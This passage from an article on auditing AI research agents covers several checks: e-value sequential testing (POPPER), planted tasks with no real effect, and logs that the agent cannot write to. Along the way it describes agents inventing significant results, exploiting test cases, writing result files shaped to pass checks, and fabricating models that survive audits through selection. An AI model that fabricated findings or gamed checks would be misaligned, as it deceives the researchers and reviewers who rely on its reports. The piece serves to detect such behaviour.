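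The time required depends on the experiment. Median attempt times in the benchmark ranged from 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though much of that time went to planning and writing.

Code can also run without errors and support a claim that another reasonable analysis would contradict, as with the two reports on vitamin D and depression. Fa and Culjak want every agent-assisted claim to come with a record of serious attempts to refute it. The agent would list other explanations and run the tests most likely to expose them. Reviewers would receive a package they could run, and could use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Researchers used to skip such work because it took time away from the next paper, but Fa and Culjak argue that this excuse is weaker now that researchers can have an agent run another test with little effort.

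POPPER, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues that Fa and Culjak describe, already does part of this. It works out what else should be true if a hypothesis is correct, then tests these consequences one after another.

An agent that can keep testing until something looks significant will eventually succeed by luck. POPPER guards against this by turning each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. One standard conversion is

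e = 1 / (2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The system multiplies the e-values as it goes and accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the risk of a false acceptance that the user tolerates. For a 5% risk, the product must reach 20. If there is no effect, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however many tests the system runs. Two results of p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5 × 5 = 25, but a result of p = 0.5 would lower the product, and the agent can't leave it out.

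According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in a fraction of the time. But it works only with existing databases, so if somebody invented the data consistently, every consequence of the hypothesis will hold in them. The method also depends on tests that could fail, and an agent rewarded when its claim survives has an incentive to choose easy ones. It would be safer to let a different agent choose the tests, one rewarded for refuting the claim.

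### Tasks with a known wrong answer

An evaluator can also test the agent instead of the report by setting a task where the evaluator knows the expected result is false. For example, the evaluator can take a real data set and shuffle the column that records which treatment each patient received. This removes any true effect, but the file looks normal and the hypothesis still sounds reasonable.

When a task contains no real effect, an honest agent that runs one proper test will still report one about 5% of the time, by chance. In 20 such tasks, it would report four or more effects less than 2% of the time, so an agent that reports that many is probably searching for significance or inventing it. If an agent invents a success in one task out of ten, 30 tasks give a 96% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

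This check doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning or an expert in the subject. It misses an agent that fabricates only when its code fails, unless the evaluator makes the code fail. An evaluator can do this by setting a task that has no honest solution, so that any reported success must be false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which programming agents exploited the test cases of such tasks.

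Eulig ran a small test of the same kind, using a false claim about photons, and his agents passed it. Nobody seems to have measured a detection rate yet for planted tasks in research or for random audits of agents' reports. The measured rates for 2025 and 2026 come mostly from tracing numbers.

### When the check becomes another expectation

Each of these checks examines a record, and people can invent records too, as did the medical student in Carlisle's example, who filled in a whole spreadsheet. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees expected fraudsters to start using the simulation tools in ordinary statistics packages, and advised journals to rely on archived materials and repeated experiments as well as statistical tests. Carlisle remarks that authors could run his methods on their own data, "authentic or not", before submitting.

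Preregistration can become a formality when authors learn to meet only the part of the requirement that editors check. Researchers register a trial by publishing its plan in advance, which is supposed to stop them from changing the outcome later. In the sample that Bramley and colleagues studied, 93% of the trials were registered, including 33 of the 35 worst, but only 5% had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper.

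An agent could learn the same lesson much faster if developers rewarded it for passing the checks. To pass the program that compares words and numbers, it would only need to write a result file whose labels matched its own paper. It might learn to do this without any plan to deceive, because attempts with matching labels scored higher.

The best protection is a record that the author or agent can't write. For a psychologist, this could be a school's own list of visitors, and for a physicist, a file that the instrument sends straight to an archive. A developer can have the computer system log every program the agent starts and store the log where the agent can't access it. Reviewers can then use the log to catch claims about experiments that never ran, although a worthless experiment that did run would still pass this check.

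Developers can also keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the finished model. This works less well if they use the measurements to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer trains ten versions that all fabricate, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing the final audit. The developer then has an 89% chance of finding at least one version that passes and releasing it.
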